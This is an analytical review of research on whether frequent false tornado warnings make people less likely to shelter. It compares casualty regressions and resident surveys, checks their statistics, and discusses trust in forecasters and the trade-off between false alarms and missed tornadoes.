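In a typical county of 1,000 square miles with a FAR of 0.74, the chance that a warning would mean damage to a resident's home was 1 in 13,000. The chance is about twice as high in the small county, although more of its warnings are officially false. People who judged warnings by the danger to themselves would therefore have more reason to shelter in the small county.

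Simmons and Sutter's main reply to such doubts is that they found the effect whether they grouped the data by state, forecast office or television market, and whether they used one year of warnings or two. It is therefore unlikely to come from an accident of state borders or from one unusual year. But the three kinds of area overlap heavily, so a region with many false alarms, old mobile homes and weak television coverage will have them whichever boundaries researchers use.

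It would be more convincing to follow the same places over time and see whether tornadoes became deadlier after false alarms increased. Sutter and Simmons could have done this by giving each state its own constant in the regression, which would control for lasting differences between states. The variables they list include a constant for each year but none for each state.

### Later casualty models

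Later researchers found the same relationship in newer data. In *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (2019), John Cho and James Kurdzo of MIT Lincoln Laboratory set out to estimate how much money better weather radars would save by improving tornado warnings. They ran a regression on tornadoes from 1998 to 2017, counting deaths and injuries together because deaths alone were too rare. The regression included the FAR, the number of people in the tornado's path, the tornado's energy, the share of people in mobile homes and whether there was a warning.

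The false-alarm term remained, and it was slightly larger in the years after forecasters replaced county warnings with polygons, so differences in county size cannot fully explain it. In August 2019, Cho and Kurdzo published an update, *Monetized Weather Radar Network Benefits for Tornado Cost Reduction*, in which the coefficient was about twice as large. The table shows the change in casualties that each coefficient implies if the FAR fell by 0.10.

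| Source | Tornadoes | Outcome | Coefficient (standard error) | Change if FAR falls by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter and Simmons | 1986–2004 | Deaths | 0.784 (0.353) | −7.5% |
| Sutter and Simmons | 1986–2004 | Injuries | 0.702 (0.262) | −6.8% |
| Cho and Kurdzo, May 2019 | 1998–2017 | Both | 0.579 (0.159) | −5.6% |
| Cho and Kurdzo, May 2019 | Oct. 2007–2017 | Both | 0.622 (0.208) | −6.0% |
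| Cho and Kurdzo, August 2019 | 1998–2018 | Both | 1.24 (0.147) | −11.7% |
| Cho and Kurdzo, August 2019 | Oct. 2007–2018 | Both | 1.17 (0.197) | −11.0% |

The coefficient doubled between May and August. Cho and Kurdzo had added data for 2018 and a variable for lead time, but the coefficient was just as high when they took lead time out again. The number of casualties in their data also rose from 15,611 to 23,675. One extra year can't explain 8,000 more casualties in a country that averages about 1,060 a year, so they must have changed the underlying records or how they matched them to tornadoes. Such a large increase after a change in the data makes the coefficient less certain than its small standard error suggests.

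Cho and Kurdzo's method is also weaker than Simmons and Sutter's for testing the cry-wolf effect. They left out the hour and the season, which they didn't need for their radar model, although the FAR and the death rate are both high at night and in winter. They also gave each place one average FAR for the years before October 2007 and another for the years after. The FAR for a tornado in 1999 therefore included false alarms from 2006, which had not happened yet. Their results confirm that tornadoes cause more casualties in places with high FARs, but are poor evidence that people there had learned to ignore warnings.

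In May, they wrote that the relationship was likely due to people taking warnings less seriously after many false alarms. By August, they wrote only that it "may be" due to this, and cited Lim and colleagues as a sign that research on the question was mixed.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed tornadoes

Forecasters were already acting on the idea that false alarms lead to deaths, and had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* described the results several years later, in 2017. Between 2011 and 2015, the false alarm ratio (FAR) fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%.

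Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, because tornadoes were more likely to kill people where the FAR was above average. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, had no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011, when tornadoes caused 252 deaths in Alabama on a single day. Nearly 80% of warnings there had been false, and he was willing to give up some lead time to reduce that number. Harold Brooks, who co-wrote the study that identified the change in threshold, was more cautious, and had called social science on the subject "difficult to conduct and often inconclusive."

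The 2009 paper gives less support to the stricter threshold than this suggests. Simmons and Sutter concluded that false alarms and lead times had effects of about equal size, so the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other. In a passage from their 2011 book that TraderPlanet reproduced, they wrote that they had "not precisely quantified" the trade-off.

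Their published figures allow a rough estimate of what the change between 2011 and 2015 did. A FAR three percentage points lower would reduce deaths by 2.3%, or about 1.4 a year:

1 − e^(−0.784 × 0.03) = 0.023

The harm from the stricter threshold depends on which tornadoes lost their warnings. If the 17-percentage-point drop in detection had applied equally to deadly and harmless tornadoes, and a warning reduces deaths by 31% to 51%, deaths would have risen by 7% to 14%, or four to eight a year. In that case, the stricter threshold would have been a serious mistake even if the cry-wolf effect were real.

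But Brooks and Correia found that most of the lost warnings were for weak tornadoes, rated EF0 or EF1 on the enhanced Fujita scale, which replaced the original in 2007. Tornadoes this weak made up 87% of those that Cho and Kurdzo counted, but only about 8% of expected deaths when weighted by Sutter and Simmons's estimates of how deadly each category is. If every lost warning was for a tornado this weak, losing the warnings would add less than one death a year.

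On that assumption, the stricter threshold saved perhaps one life a year if the 2010 estimate of the cry-wolf effect is right. If there is no such effect, it led to a fraction of one additional death a year. Losing the warnings for even a few strong tornadoes would reverse the gain. Eric Waage, who directs emergency management in Hennepin County, Minnesota, told The Christian Science Monitor that small tornadoes in most of his state hit cornfields and forests. The same tornado would be more dangerous in a mobile home park.

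Reducing false alarms also saves time, which is a reason to do it even if it doesn't change how people respond to the next warning. Cho and Kurdzo estimated that replacing county warnings with polygons was worth $732 million a year.

Forecasters in Birmingham reduced false alarms without missing a larger share of tornadoes. According to the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, the local office's false alarm rate fell from 83.0% between October 2007 and March 2011 to 58.3% between May 2011 and May 2014. The office detected 70.6% of tornadoes in both periods, and the average lead time fell by only nine seconds. Its tornado warnings fell from about 12 a month to fewer than four.

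The Birmingham forecasters credited research as well as better radar. They had found, for example, that rotating storms in Alabama are more likely to produce tornadoes when the cloud base is about 2,300 to 2,600 feet above the ground. Their comparison leaves out April 2011, and the storms of the later period may have been easier to judge. If Sutter and Simmons's coefficient held for so large a change, deaths per tornado in the area would fall by about 18%. Comparing the area before and after such a change would also test the cry-wolf effect better than comparing Alabama with Kansas, because the housing and television stations would stay much the same.

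Another option is to keep issuing warnings on weaker evidence but make warnings of the most dangerous tornadoes stand out. *Do we warn too much* (2011), a post on meteorologist Jon Davies's website, complained that forecasters were issuing many warnings in conditions that could produce only weak or brief tornadoes, and that readers often could not tell these from warnings of much worse ones. The National Weather Service now has a higher grade of warning, the tornado emergency, for a confirmed tornado that is likely to cause catastrophic damage.

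Tornado emergencies are almost never false. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) reports a false alarm ratio of 0.03 for them, against 0.69 for all tornado warnings. All three false emergencies were for the same thunderstorm in northern Arkansas in April 2022, when strong winds and poor visibility probably led to mistaken reports of tornado damage. Forecasters normally wait for confirmation of a tornado before declaring an emergency, so a low ratio is expected. They declared one for 60% of the tornadoes that killed ten or more people but for only 18% of all deadly tornadoes, so in most deadly tornadoes people still have to decide whether to trust an ordinary warning.

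## Surveys that match local false-alarm records with what people did

Casualty records show who was hurt but not who took shelter. Two research teams have asked residents what they did when a tornado threatened, and compared the answers with the official false-alarm ratio (FAR) of each person's county. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with a high FAR were less likely to do anything, and much less likely to take shelter. Lim and colleagues (2019) found no link between a county's FAR and what its residents did.

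### Telephone interviews after 17 storms

Trainor and colleagues worked in three-week cycles from 2008 to 2010, mostly in spring and summer. In the first week, a "storm searcher" checked television news and National Weather Service warnings to choose a county. Interviewers then telephoned households there for two weeks, so people were describing an event from the past month. The team completed 804 interviews about 17 events in 11 states, with 17 to 91 interviews per event.

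To work this fast, the interviewers tried each number at most four times, where most telephone surveys try 10 to 12, and only 11% of households responded. They also called only landlines. As a result, 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with about 13% of the residents of these counties, and two-thirds were women. People who take storms seriously may be more willing to spend half an hour talking about one, which would inflate the share who said they had acted. That would distort a comparison between counties only if it happened more in some counties than in others.

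Fourteen of the 17 events had a confirmed tornado, because the team looked for storms likely to produce one. In three of them, a tornado reached EF4, the second-highest rating. The events in Tulsa and Denver were false alarms, and assessments of the one at Rush Springs, Oklahoma, conflicted. The tornado in the Bronx was a missed event, so the 17 people interviewed there had no tornado warning to respond to.

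Interviewers asked whether people had done anything to protect themselves, their families or their property, and then what they had done. Trainor and colleagues sorted the answers into doing nothing, seeking information or protecting property, and sheltering. They do not give the size of each group, but their published correlations imply that about 16% of people did nothing, 47% sought information or protected property, and 37% sheltered. The 37% is close to the share in an earlier estimate that allowed for people who ignore warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that storm-based warnings would save more than 160 million person-hours under warnings each year, and that people would have spent 66 million of those hours, or about 40%, sheltering.

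For each county, Trainor and colleagues averaged the FAR over three years, up to and including the year of the event. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × FAR + effects of all the other variables

Here *p* is the chance that a person acted, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of acting. The other variables included age, sex, race, children at home, a family emergency plan, experience of tornadoes, trust in local forecasters and the number of tornadoes in the county.

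Each additional percentage point of FAR lowered the log-odds of taking any action by 0.020. In a second regression, which compared each kind of action with doing nothing, each point lowered the log-odds of seeking information or protecting property by 0.027 and the log-odds of sheltering by 0.049.

The shares above make it possible to turn these coefficients into numbers of people. If the FAR were 20 points higher:

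Did nothing: 0.156 (unchanged, as the baseline)

Sought information or protected property: 0.472 × e^(−0.027 × 20) = 0.275

Sheltered: 0.372 × e^(−0.049 × 20) = 0.140

Share sheltering = 0.140 ÷ (0.156 + 0.275 + 0.140) = about 24%

Sheltering would fall from 37% of people to about 24%, and the share doing nothing would rise from 16% to 27%. Between a FAR of 0.65 and one of 0.80, sheltering would fall by about a quarter. Strict probability matching predicted a drop of more than 40% over that range, and the online experiment with imaginary seasons implied a drop of 3 or 4%. The survey result is large enough to account for the extra deaths that Sutter and Simmons found where false alarms were common.

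Other factors mattered more than the FAR. Having no family emergency plan lowered the log-odds of acting by 0.770, as much as a 38-point increase in the FAR. The simple correlation between the FAR and sheltering was −0.196, so the FAR accounted for about 4% of the variation in who sheltered. Trainor and colleagues believed they had the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the FAR and protective action, but they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

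### An online survey of the Southeast

Lim and colleagues surveyed adults in 12 southeastern states in July and August 2016. The survey company Qualtrics recruited them online, using quotas so that the sample would resemble the region's population. After the team removed people who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly, 4,049 responses remained. Of these, 995 came from people in mobile homes, whom Lim and colleagues say the telephone survey had left out. Nearly a third of the people surveyed lived in Florida.

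The team used four questionnaires, two for mobile-home residents and two for everyone else, and analyzed them in pairs, producing two separate estimates. They took tornado warnings from July 2011 to July 2016 from a database at Iowa State University, calculated each county's FAR, and matched it to respondents by zip code. They asked respondents whether they had received a watch or warning and whether they had then taken physical action, "like going to a safe place in your home or collecting supplies."

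The county's FAR did not predict how much action people reported. The coefficient was 0.566 (standard error 0.434) in the first pair of surveys and 0.291 (standard error 0.482) in the second. Both are positive, so people reported slightly more action where false alarms were more common, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The number of warnings did not predict action either. Ten more warnings in five years were associated with 15% higher odds of acting in the first pair and about 11% higher odds in the second, but again neither difference is distinguishable from zero. There was therefore no sign that residents tired of warnings simply because they received many.

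Lim and colleagues also asked people who had not acted for their reasons, and allowed more than one answer. The most common reason, which 1,341 people chose, was that they did not think the storm was a threat. Another 868 chose a previous experience that suggested they were not in danger, and 459 did not believe the alert was accurate. The second reason could reflect a cry-wolf effect, but it could equally reflect experience of a real tornado that passed a few miles away. The team concluded that forecasters should issue a warning when in doubt.

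### The two results on one scale

The coefficients in the two papers look very different partly because Trainor and colleagues measured the FAR in percentage points, from 0 to 100, while Lim and colleagues measured it as a fraction, from 0 to 1. They are easier to compare when each is converted to an odds ratio for two counties whose FARs differ by 20 percentage points. This ratio is the odds of acting in the county with more false alarms divided by the odds in the other. A ratio below 1 means people are less likely to act where false alarms are more common.

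Trainor and colleagues, any action: e^(−0.020 × 20) = 0.67

Lim and colleagues, first pair: e^(0.566 × 0.20) = 1.12

| Survey | Action | Odds ratio for a FAR 20 points higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Any action | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| Trainor and colleagues | Sought information or protected property | 0.58 | 0.38 to 0.90 |
| Trainor and colleagues | Sheltered | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.60 |
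| Lim and colleagues, first pair | Physical action | 1.12 | 0.94 to 1.33 |
| Lim and colleagues, second pair | Physical action | 1.06 | 0.88 to 1.28 |
| Lim and colleagues, both pairs combined | Physical action | 1.09 | 0.96 to 1.24 |

Lim and colleagues found no effect, though their study could easily have detected one as large as the telephone survey's. The lower end of their combined interval is 0.96, so on their data a FAR 20 points higher would reduce the odds of acting by about 4% at most. The two results for any kind of action are 3.2 standard errors apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Either the surveys measured different things, or at least one of them is less precise than its published standard errors suggest.

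The telephone survey's results seem inconsistent with each other. "Any action" means either sheltering or one of the lesser steps, so its odds ratio should fall between the ratios for those two, 0.38 and 0.58, but it is 0.67. The results for having no children at home have the same problem. It cut the odds of any action by nearly 60% in the first regression but had no clear effect on either kind of action in the second.

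The two regressions must therefore rest on different people or different answers. The fit statistics imply that the first included about 367 of the 804 people and the second about 319, presumably because the others had not answered every question. They also imply that answers to the plain yes-or-no question split roughly 60 to 40, but that only about one person in six did nothing according to the list of specific actions. Some people may have answered that they took no action and then, when asked what they did, mentioned turning on the television to watch the radar.

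The regressions by Lim and colleagues also left people out, but they still used about 1,330 and 1,190.

### Seventeen storms

Everyone whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed after the same storm lived in the same county and had the same FAR. The telephone survey therefore has at most 17 different FAR values, however many people took part. People in the same storm also faced the same tornado at the same time of day and had the same television coverage, so they probably behaved similarly for reasons unrelated to past false alarms.

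Statisticians call this clustering. An ordinary regression treats each person as an independent test of the FAR, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Trainor and colleagues describe no adjustment for it. The size of the problem depends on how much storms differ:

Inflation of the variance = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of people per storm and *ρ* is the share of the variation in behavior that lies between storms instead of between neighbors. The first regression had about 21.6 people per storm. If *ρ* was 0.10:

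Inflation of the variance = 1 + 20.6 × 0.10 = 3.06

Inflation of the standard error = √3.06 = 1.75

The 95% interval for any action would then run from 0.41 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The interval for sheltering would run from 0.17 to 0.82, which still excludes 1. The contradiction between the two surveys would also be less clear, because their results for any action would differ by 1.9 standard errors instead of 3.2.

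A *ρ* of 0.10 is a guess. It means that the share of people who acted in a storm typically differed from the average by about 15 percentage points. Differences of that size would be unsurprising, since the events ranged from a false alarm in Denver to an EF4 tornado in Kansas. The typical difference would have to reach about 21 points for the sheltering result to lose its statistical significance. That is possible, but storms would have to differ a great deal in ways the other variables do not capture.

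A more awkward problem is that the FAR for each county included the year of the storm, and so probably the storm itself. Suppose that a county had eight warnings over the period, and that six of the other seven were false. Its FAR then depends on what happened on the day of the interviews' storm:

If that warning was a hit: FAR = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

If that warning was a false alarm: FAR = 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875

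People are more likely to shelter when there really is a tornado, because they may see it, hear it, or watch it approach on live television. A real tornado would therefore both lower a county's FAR and increase sheltering, so the two would be linked in the survey even if nobody remembered an earlier false alarm. An outbreak with several verified warnings on one day, such as the one in Pottawatomie County, Oklahoma, where three tornadoes touched down, could lower the FAR more than a single verified warning would. The regressions control for the average number of tornadoes in the county, which may remove part of this bias, but not for whether the storm in question produced a tornado or how strong it was.

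The bias would be worst for the earliest storms. Trainor and colleagues say their false-alarm data run from October 2007 to December 2010, so the "three years" for the four storms of summer 2008 can have covered no more than 15 months, and the later warnings in that period may have come after the interviews. Recalculating each county's FAR from only the warnings before the storm would fix this and show how much of the effect remains.

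### Thirteen warnings in five years

The survey by Lim and colleagues covers far more counties, but its measure of false alarms is crude. The average county in their data had about 13 tornado warnings in five years and a false-alarm ratio (FAR) of about 0.87, well above the national figure of roughly 0.70 for those years. Warning polygons that cross county lines may explain part of the gap, since a warning can cover parts of three counties while the tornado touches only one.

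About 30% of the people surveyed lived in counties with a FAR of 100%. This does not necessarily mean that their forecasters were worse. If each warning has an 87% chance of being false, a county with five warnings has an even chance of seeing nothing but false alarms:

Chance that all five are false = 0.87^5 = 0.50

Luck has a large influence even in a county with an average number of warnings:

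Variation from luck = √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 12.6) = 0.095

Actual variation between counties = 0.149

Squaring and dividing these suggests that luck accounts for about 40% of the differences in FAR in the first pair of surveys and 46% in the second. The true shares are probably higher, because many counties had far fewer than 13 warnings.

Whether this matters depends on how a cry-wolf effect would work. If people respond to the false alarms they have lived through, a run of false alarms due to bad luck should weaken their response as much as one due to bad forecasting, and the recorded FAR is the right measure. But a household's experience can differ from its county's record. Both surveys used data from the era of polygon warnings, which cover only 25 to 30% of the area that county warnings did. A typical household would therefore have been inside the polygon for three or four of its county's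 13 warnings. In a county with an average FAR, about six in ten households would have had only false alarms in those five years, just like every household in a county with a FAR of 100%. Sirens that sound across a whole county, and television stations that cover every warning nearby, would make people aware of more warnings but would also make experiences in neighboring counties more alike.

Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, but they would have to be severe to reconcile the two surveys. If only 57% of the variation in FAR is meaningful and one person in five misremembers whether they acted, the effect would appear at about a third of its true size (0.57 × 0.6 = 0.34). Correcting for that would move the lower end of the combined interval from 0.96 to about 0.90, still far from 0.67. The errors would have to remove nine-tenths of an effect of that size to hide it.

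Trainor and colleagues had the same difficulty with county records, over a shorter period. If a county's FAR is a poor guide to what its residents have experienced, their survey should have found a weak effect too. Instead, the survey covered few counties and found a strong effect, which is a reason to suspect that differences between the storms produced part of it.

The range of FARs is another possible explanation. Most counties in the southeastern survey had very high FARs, so it mainly compared places where nearly all warnings were false with places where all of them were. People who stop sheltering once more than half of warnings are false would have stopped in almost all of these counties. They would produce a cry-wolf effect between FARs of 0.50 and 0.80 but none between 0.80 and 1.00. The telephone survey may have covered more of the lower range, although Trainor and colleagues do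 not list each county's FAR.

The same evidence counts against probability matching. If people had matched their responses to their county's actual FAR, nobody in the counties with a FAR of 100% would have acted. Nearly a third of the people surveyed lived in those counties, so the coefficients for the FAR would have been strongly negative.

### Comparing states or comparing neighbors

Lim and colleagues controlled for the state each person lived in, so in effect they compared Alabama counties with each other rather than with Virginia counties. Differences between whole states, such as how well schools teach tornado safety, therefore can't explain the result.

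Comparing neighboring counties may also have removed the differences in false-alarm history that affect how people respond. Simmons and Sutter found their link between false alarms and deaths by comparing states, forecast offices and television markets, where the false-alarm ratio reflects hundreds of warnings. People who learn about false alarms from the same local television station will form much the same impression of them, whatever their own county's record. If people respond to their region's reputation for false alarms, the cry-wolf effect could be strong between states and almost undetectable between neighboring counties.

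Trainor and colleagues used no state controls, so their result could include an effect of this kind. It could also reflect other differences between states such as Oklahoma and Michigan. A third of their interviews came from six events in Oklahoma, so if Oklahomans treat tornado warnings differently from other Americans, that would affect the estimate whether or not false alarms caused the difference. Each survey avoided one error but risked the other. Residents' own estimates of how common false alarms were did not follow their county's official ratio in either regression, which makes it harder to see how small differences between neighboring counties could have changed what people did.

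### What people were remembering

The surveys also asked about different events. Trainor and colleagues asked about a particular storm a few weeks earlier. The four questionnaires that Lim and colleagues used asked people to recall their last tornado event, according to *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings* (Liu, Egnoto and Lim, 2019), which mentions no limit on how long ago that event could have been.

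Some people may have been recalling an event from years earlier. For an Alabama resident whose last tornado event was the April 2011 outbreak, every false alarm in the record, which began in July 2011, would have come after the behavior it was meant to explain. People may also have moved to another county since the event. Such errors, like ordinary forgetting, would weaken any link between the FAR and action.

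The surveys also defined "action" differently. Lim and colleagues counted both collecting supplies and going to a safe place, whether people did so after a watch or after a warning. Someone who put batteries in a flashlight during a six-hour watch and then ignored the warning would have counted as taking action. The strongest effect in the telephone survey was on sheltering, the response that takes the most effort and the one that saves lives. If false alarms mainly make people replace sheltering with something easier, a question that combines the two would miss much of the change.

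Respondents to the two surveys also had different reasons to act. The telephone survey mostly reached people in counties that a tornado had just struck, while the online survey covered a whole region regardless of recent storms. Someone who has just lived through a tornado may remember their decision well but may also be more inclined to describe it as sensible.

These differences give more reason to doubt the size of the effect in the telephone survey than its direction. The survey's result for sheltering holds up under a moderate amount of clustering, and no other result in either survey concerns sheltering alone. But the storms that produced a real tornado also lowered their own county's FAR, and nobody has published a version of the analysis without that flaw. The southeastern survey is good evidence that, when FARs are very high, differences between neighboring counties have little influence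 on whether people take any action, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they take shelter.

### Tracking phones instead of asking

Much of the newer research on how people respond to tornado warnings does not test the effect of the local FAR on behavior. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, describe the evidence on false alarms as mixed and note that it comes mainly from experiments and from surveys taken at a single time. *Tornadoes Without Warning* includes a survey of 287 residents of Knox County after a tornado that had no tornado warning. More of them had received the severe thunderstorm warning than the earlier tornado watch, probably because the threat of destructive wind set off an alert on their phones. The thunderstorm warning said that a tornado was possible, but this seemed to do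 little to make people expect one. The survey is useful for understanding missed events, but it cannot show how responses vary with the local FAR because it covers only one county.

In a University of Oklahoma master's thesis, *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) showed 347 people three simulated tornado warnings and found little sign that they were tired of such messages. People who reported more fatigue trusted forecasters more. However, three simulated warnings in one sitting are a mild test, and Fields measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

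Location data from phones and cars can show what people did without relying on their memory. Researchers at the University of Alabama used such data to compare travel in Tuscaloosa during tornado watches and warnings with travel at normal times. They describe the work in *Mobility as a Hazard Signal*, a post on the website of INRIX, the company that supplied the data. People made fewer trips during watches and fewer still during warnings. Traffic slowed or kept its usual speed, and speeds gradually returned to normal after the warning ended.

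This shows that warnings change behavior, but not that people shelter. A family watching the clouds from the porch makes no trips, just like a family in the basement. Heavy rain would also keep people at home without any warning. The Alabama researchers hope to use the routes of individual vehicles to distinguish people who cancelled a trip from people who drove to shelter, which would be especially useful for studying mobile-home residents. They did not compare the response after many false alarms with the response after few. They plan to add Birmingham, but the same forecast office serves both cities, so comparing them would reveal little about how an office's FAR affects the response.

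Larger studies of phone data concern other dangers, and their results can easily be mistaken for a cry-wolf effect. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS evacuation alerts* (2025) followed 580,000 devices during the wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. After the first evacuation alerts, the number of connected devices fell by 80% within an hour and a half. Later alerts had less and less effect. This would have happened even if everyone believed them, because people who had already fled could not flee again, so the decline does not by itself show fatigue. Many people also left areas that had received no alert.

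Air-raid alerts in Ukraine provide a much longer series. David Van Dijcke, Austin Wright and Mark Polyak studied more than 3,000 alerts sent through a smartphone app in *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. They used location data from 17 million devices, about 60% of those connected in the country, and compared movement just before and just after each alert, so the alert was the main thing that had changed. People moved quickly to shelter, and the response may have prevented as many as 45% of casualties in the first few months, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

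People then responded less to the alerts as the war went on. Van Dijcke and his colleagues tested whether people had learned how reliable the alerts were and adjusted to it, as they would under a cry-wolf effect. They found that neither this nor better ways of sheltering could explain the decline.

Ukrainians received thousands of alerts during an invasion, while people in the southeastern survey lived in counties with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so the same weariness may not appear in Alabama. But the Ukrainian result is still relevant to tornado studies, because places with a high FAR may also have more warnings. A weaker response there could come from the number of warnings, the share that were false, or both, and a study could easily confuse the two. Lim and colleagues included them as separate variables and found no effect of either. Trainor and colleagues controlled for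 the number of tornadoes in each county but not for the number of warnings.

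## What people perceive as false alarms, and what that does to trust

In the simplest explanation of a cry-wolf effect, people notice that warnings were false, trust warnings less, and do less when the next one comes. But false warnings can be hard to notice. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service neither tells residents when a warning was false nor publicizes the yearly false-alarm ratio (FAR) for their area. People have to form their own impression, and they disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

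### What residents call a false alarm

In the telephone survey after 17 storms, interviewers asked people to describe a false alarm and typed their answers word for word. Three coders sorted the answers into six groups.

| What people said a false alarm is | Share |
|---|---|
| A justified warning that did not come true | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause | 35.2% |
| Did not know | 8.5% |
| A siren test or malfunction | 6.8% |
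| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The most common definition people gave of a false alarm was also the closest to the official one. People who gave it mentioned funnel clouds that never touched down and storms that went another way. Those who described false alarms as warnings without good cause gave causes ranging from a spotter's honest mistake to lying.

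About three-quarters of the people interviewed therefore volunteered an opinion on whether there had been a good reason to warn, a question official scoring ignores. Trainor and colleagues see this as support for the proposal in *False alarms and close calls* to grade warnings by how wrong they were. The finding only loosely supports that proposal, though, because a close call is a warning that nearly came true, whereas residents were judging whether the warning had been reasonable. A forecaster can have excellent grounds for a warning that misses completely.

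People who defined false alarms as unjustified tended to think they were more common (correlation 0.152), while people who defined them as justified tended to think they were rarer (−0.156). When Trainor and colleagues controlled for other variables, the result for the unjustified definition reversed, which they found hard to interpret. The reversal may come from how they labeled the results. Their table gives figures for men, white people and people without children, which are the groups they coded as zero. Its figure for the unjustified definition may likewise describe the people who did not give that definition, in which case it agrees with the correlation.

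Some people's counts of false alarms include alerts that official scoring leaves out. Lim and colleagues cite interviews in three southern states in which residents called a watch, a warning or a siren a false alarm if no tornado was clearly present. People who count six-hour watches will remember many more false alarms than the official record contains, and counting siren tests could add one a week.

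### Guesses and records

The telephone interviewers also asked how frequent false alarms were locally, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent). Nearly two-thirds of people (64.8%) answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had an official FAR above 50%. The interviews took place within a month of the storm, and most of the storms had produced a tornado, which may have made people forget earlier false alarms. Trainor and colleagues saw the same pattern in another of their surveys, but that one also came soon after a storm.

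The southeastern survey did not follow a particular storm, but people there still gave low estimates. On a scale from 0 to 100, they put the frequency of false alarms at 39 on average, while the actual FAR averaged 87%. Mobile home residents gave slightly lower estimates than other people (36 versus 40). Answers clustered at the low, middle and high parts of the scale.

Lim and colleagues asked people how frequent false alarms were, from 0 ("never") to 100 ("certainly"), not what share of warnings had been false. Someone who had received two warnings in five years, both false, could reasonably answer that false alarms were infrequent. The answers therefore don't establish the study's conclusion that people think warnings are far more accurate than they are.

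The answer also depends on the definition. In the national count described earlier, only 31.6% of official false alarms came on days when the forecast office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its area. Suppose that a resident of the Southeast calls a warning false only on such days:

Share of warnings that look false = 0.87 × 0.316 = 0.27

A neighbor who counts every warning as false unless their own home is damaged would put the share at nearly 100%. The average guess of 39% lies between the two. The calculation is rough because the 31.6% is a national figure from 2000 to 2004, but it shows that a low guess isn't necessarily mistaken.

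The correlations with county records are better evidence that people do not know their local FAR, because a correlation does not depend on whether the average guess is right. If people noticed differences in FAR, guesses should be higher in a county with a FAR of 0.95 than in one with a FAR of 0.70. Lim and colleagues found correlations of only 0.013 and 0.009 between guesses and actual FARs. With nearly 2,000 people in each comparison, a true correlation above about 0.06 is unlikely, so county records explain at most about 0.3% of the variation in guesses. In the telephone survey, the correlation was 0.075, or about 0.6% of the variation, and was no longer distinguishable from zero after Trainor and colleagues controlled for trust and other variables.

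Students at a large Nebraska university disagreed about the FAR about as widely as adults across 12 southeastern states. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates there. According to Lim and colleagues, the students' estimates averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The standard deviation among the southeastern adults was 28. Students on one campus hear the same sirens, so most of their disagreement must come from something other than the local record, although many had grown up with other towns' warnings.

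Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, reached a more favorable conclusion about what people notice. They matched a large regional survey to the National Weather Service's archives of warnings and tornadoes, and found that whether people thought their warning system was accurate or full of errors depended partly on what they had actually experienced, and partly on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. A 2013 conference abstract by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, with the same title, describes what is presumably the same survey, conducted over the internet in September 2012 with 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

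The conflict with the other two surveys may be mostly due to sample size. In a sample of 4,006, a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, so a link as weak as the one in the telephone survey would be easy to detect. Ripberger and colleagues also considered missed events, and people notice a tornado that arrives without a warning much more easily than a warning that expires without a tornado. Lim and colleagues used county records, which depended heavily on chance and often did not match a household's experience. People probably have some sense of how accurate their warnings have been, but the official record has only a small influence on what they believe.

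### Trust, and the cost of missed tornadoes

Ripberger and colleagues also asked people how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service, and how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. People who perceived more errors trusted the agency less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action. According to Lim and colleagues' summary of the study, false alarms and missed events both reduced trust and people's intention to respond.

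This matters for forecasters, who can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. In the invented county used earlier, there were seven tornadoes and 20 warnings, with a FAR of 0.75. By Brooks and Correia's model, lowering the FAR to 0.70 would reduce detection by about ten percentage points:

Hits = 7 × 0.61 = 4.3, down from 5

Missed events = 7 − 4.3 = 2.7, up from 2

False alarms = 4.3 × 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 10, down from 15

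With the stricter threshold, the county would have five fewer false alarms and 0.7 more missed tornadoes, or about seven false alarms avoided for each extra tornado missed. Trust would rise only if one missed tornado damaged it less than seven false alarms do. Many of the missed tornadoes would be weak ones that few people hear about, which favors the stricter threshold. But a tornado that wrecks a street without warning could be on the local news for a week, and that could damage trust much more.

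The effect of missed events on sheltering is less certain than their effect on trust. Ripberger and colleagues inferred the effect on sheltering from their findings that errors go with lower trust and that lower trust goes with a weaker intended response. But a tornado that comes without warning may also frighten people into taking the next warning more seriously, even if they trust forecasters less. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' online experiment, the participants who had suffered the most missed disasters offered the most for protection after a warning.

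Modelers have begun to use the chain anyway. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes a simulation of flood warnings in which public trust depends on recent forecast successes and failures. The simulation produces a cry-wolf effect, but this would be expected from its assumption about trust, so it is not evidence that real residents behave this way.

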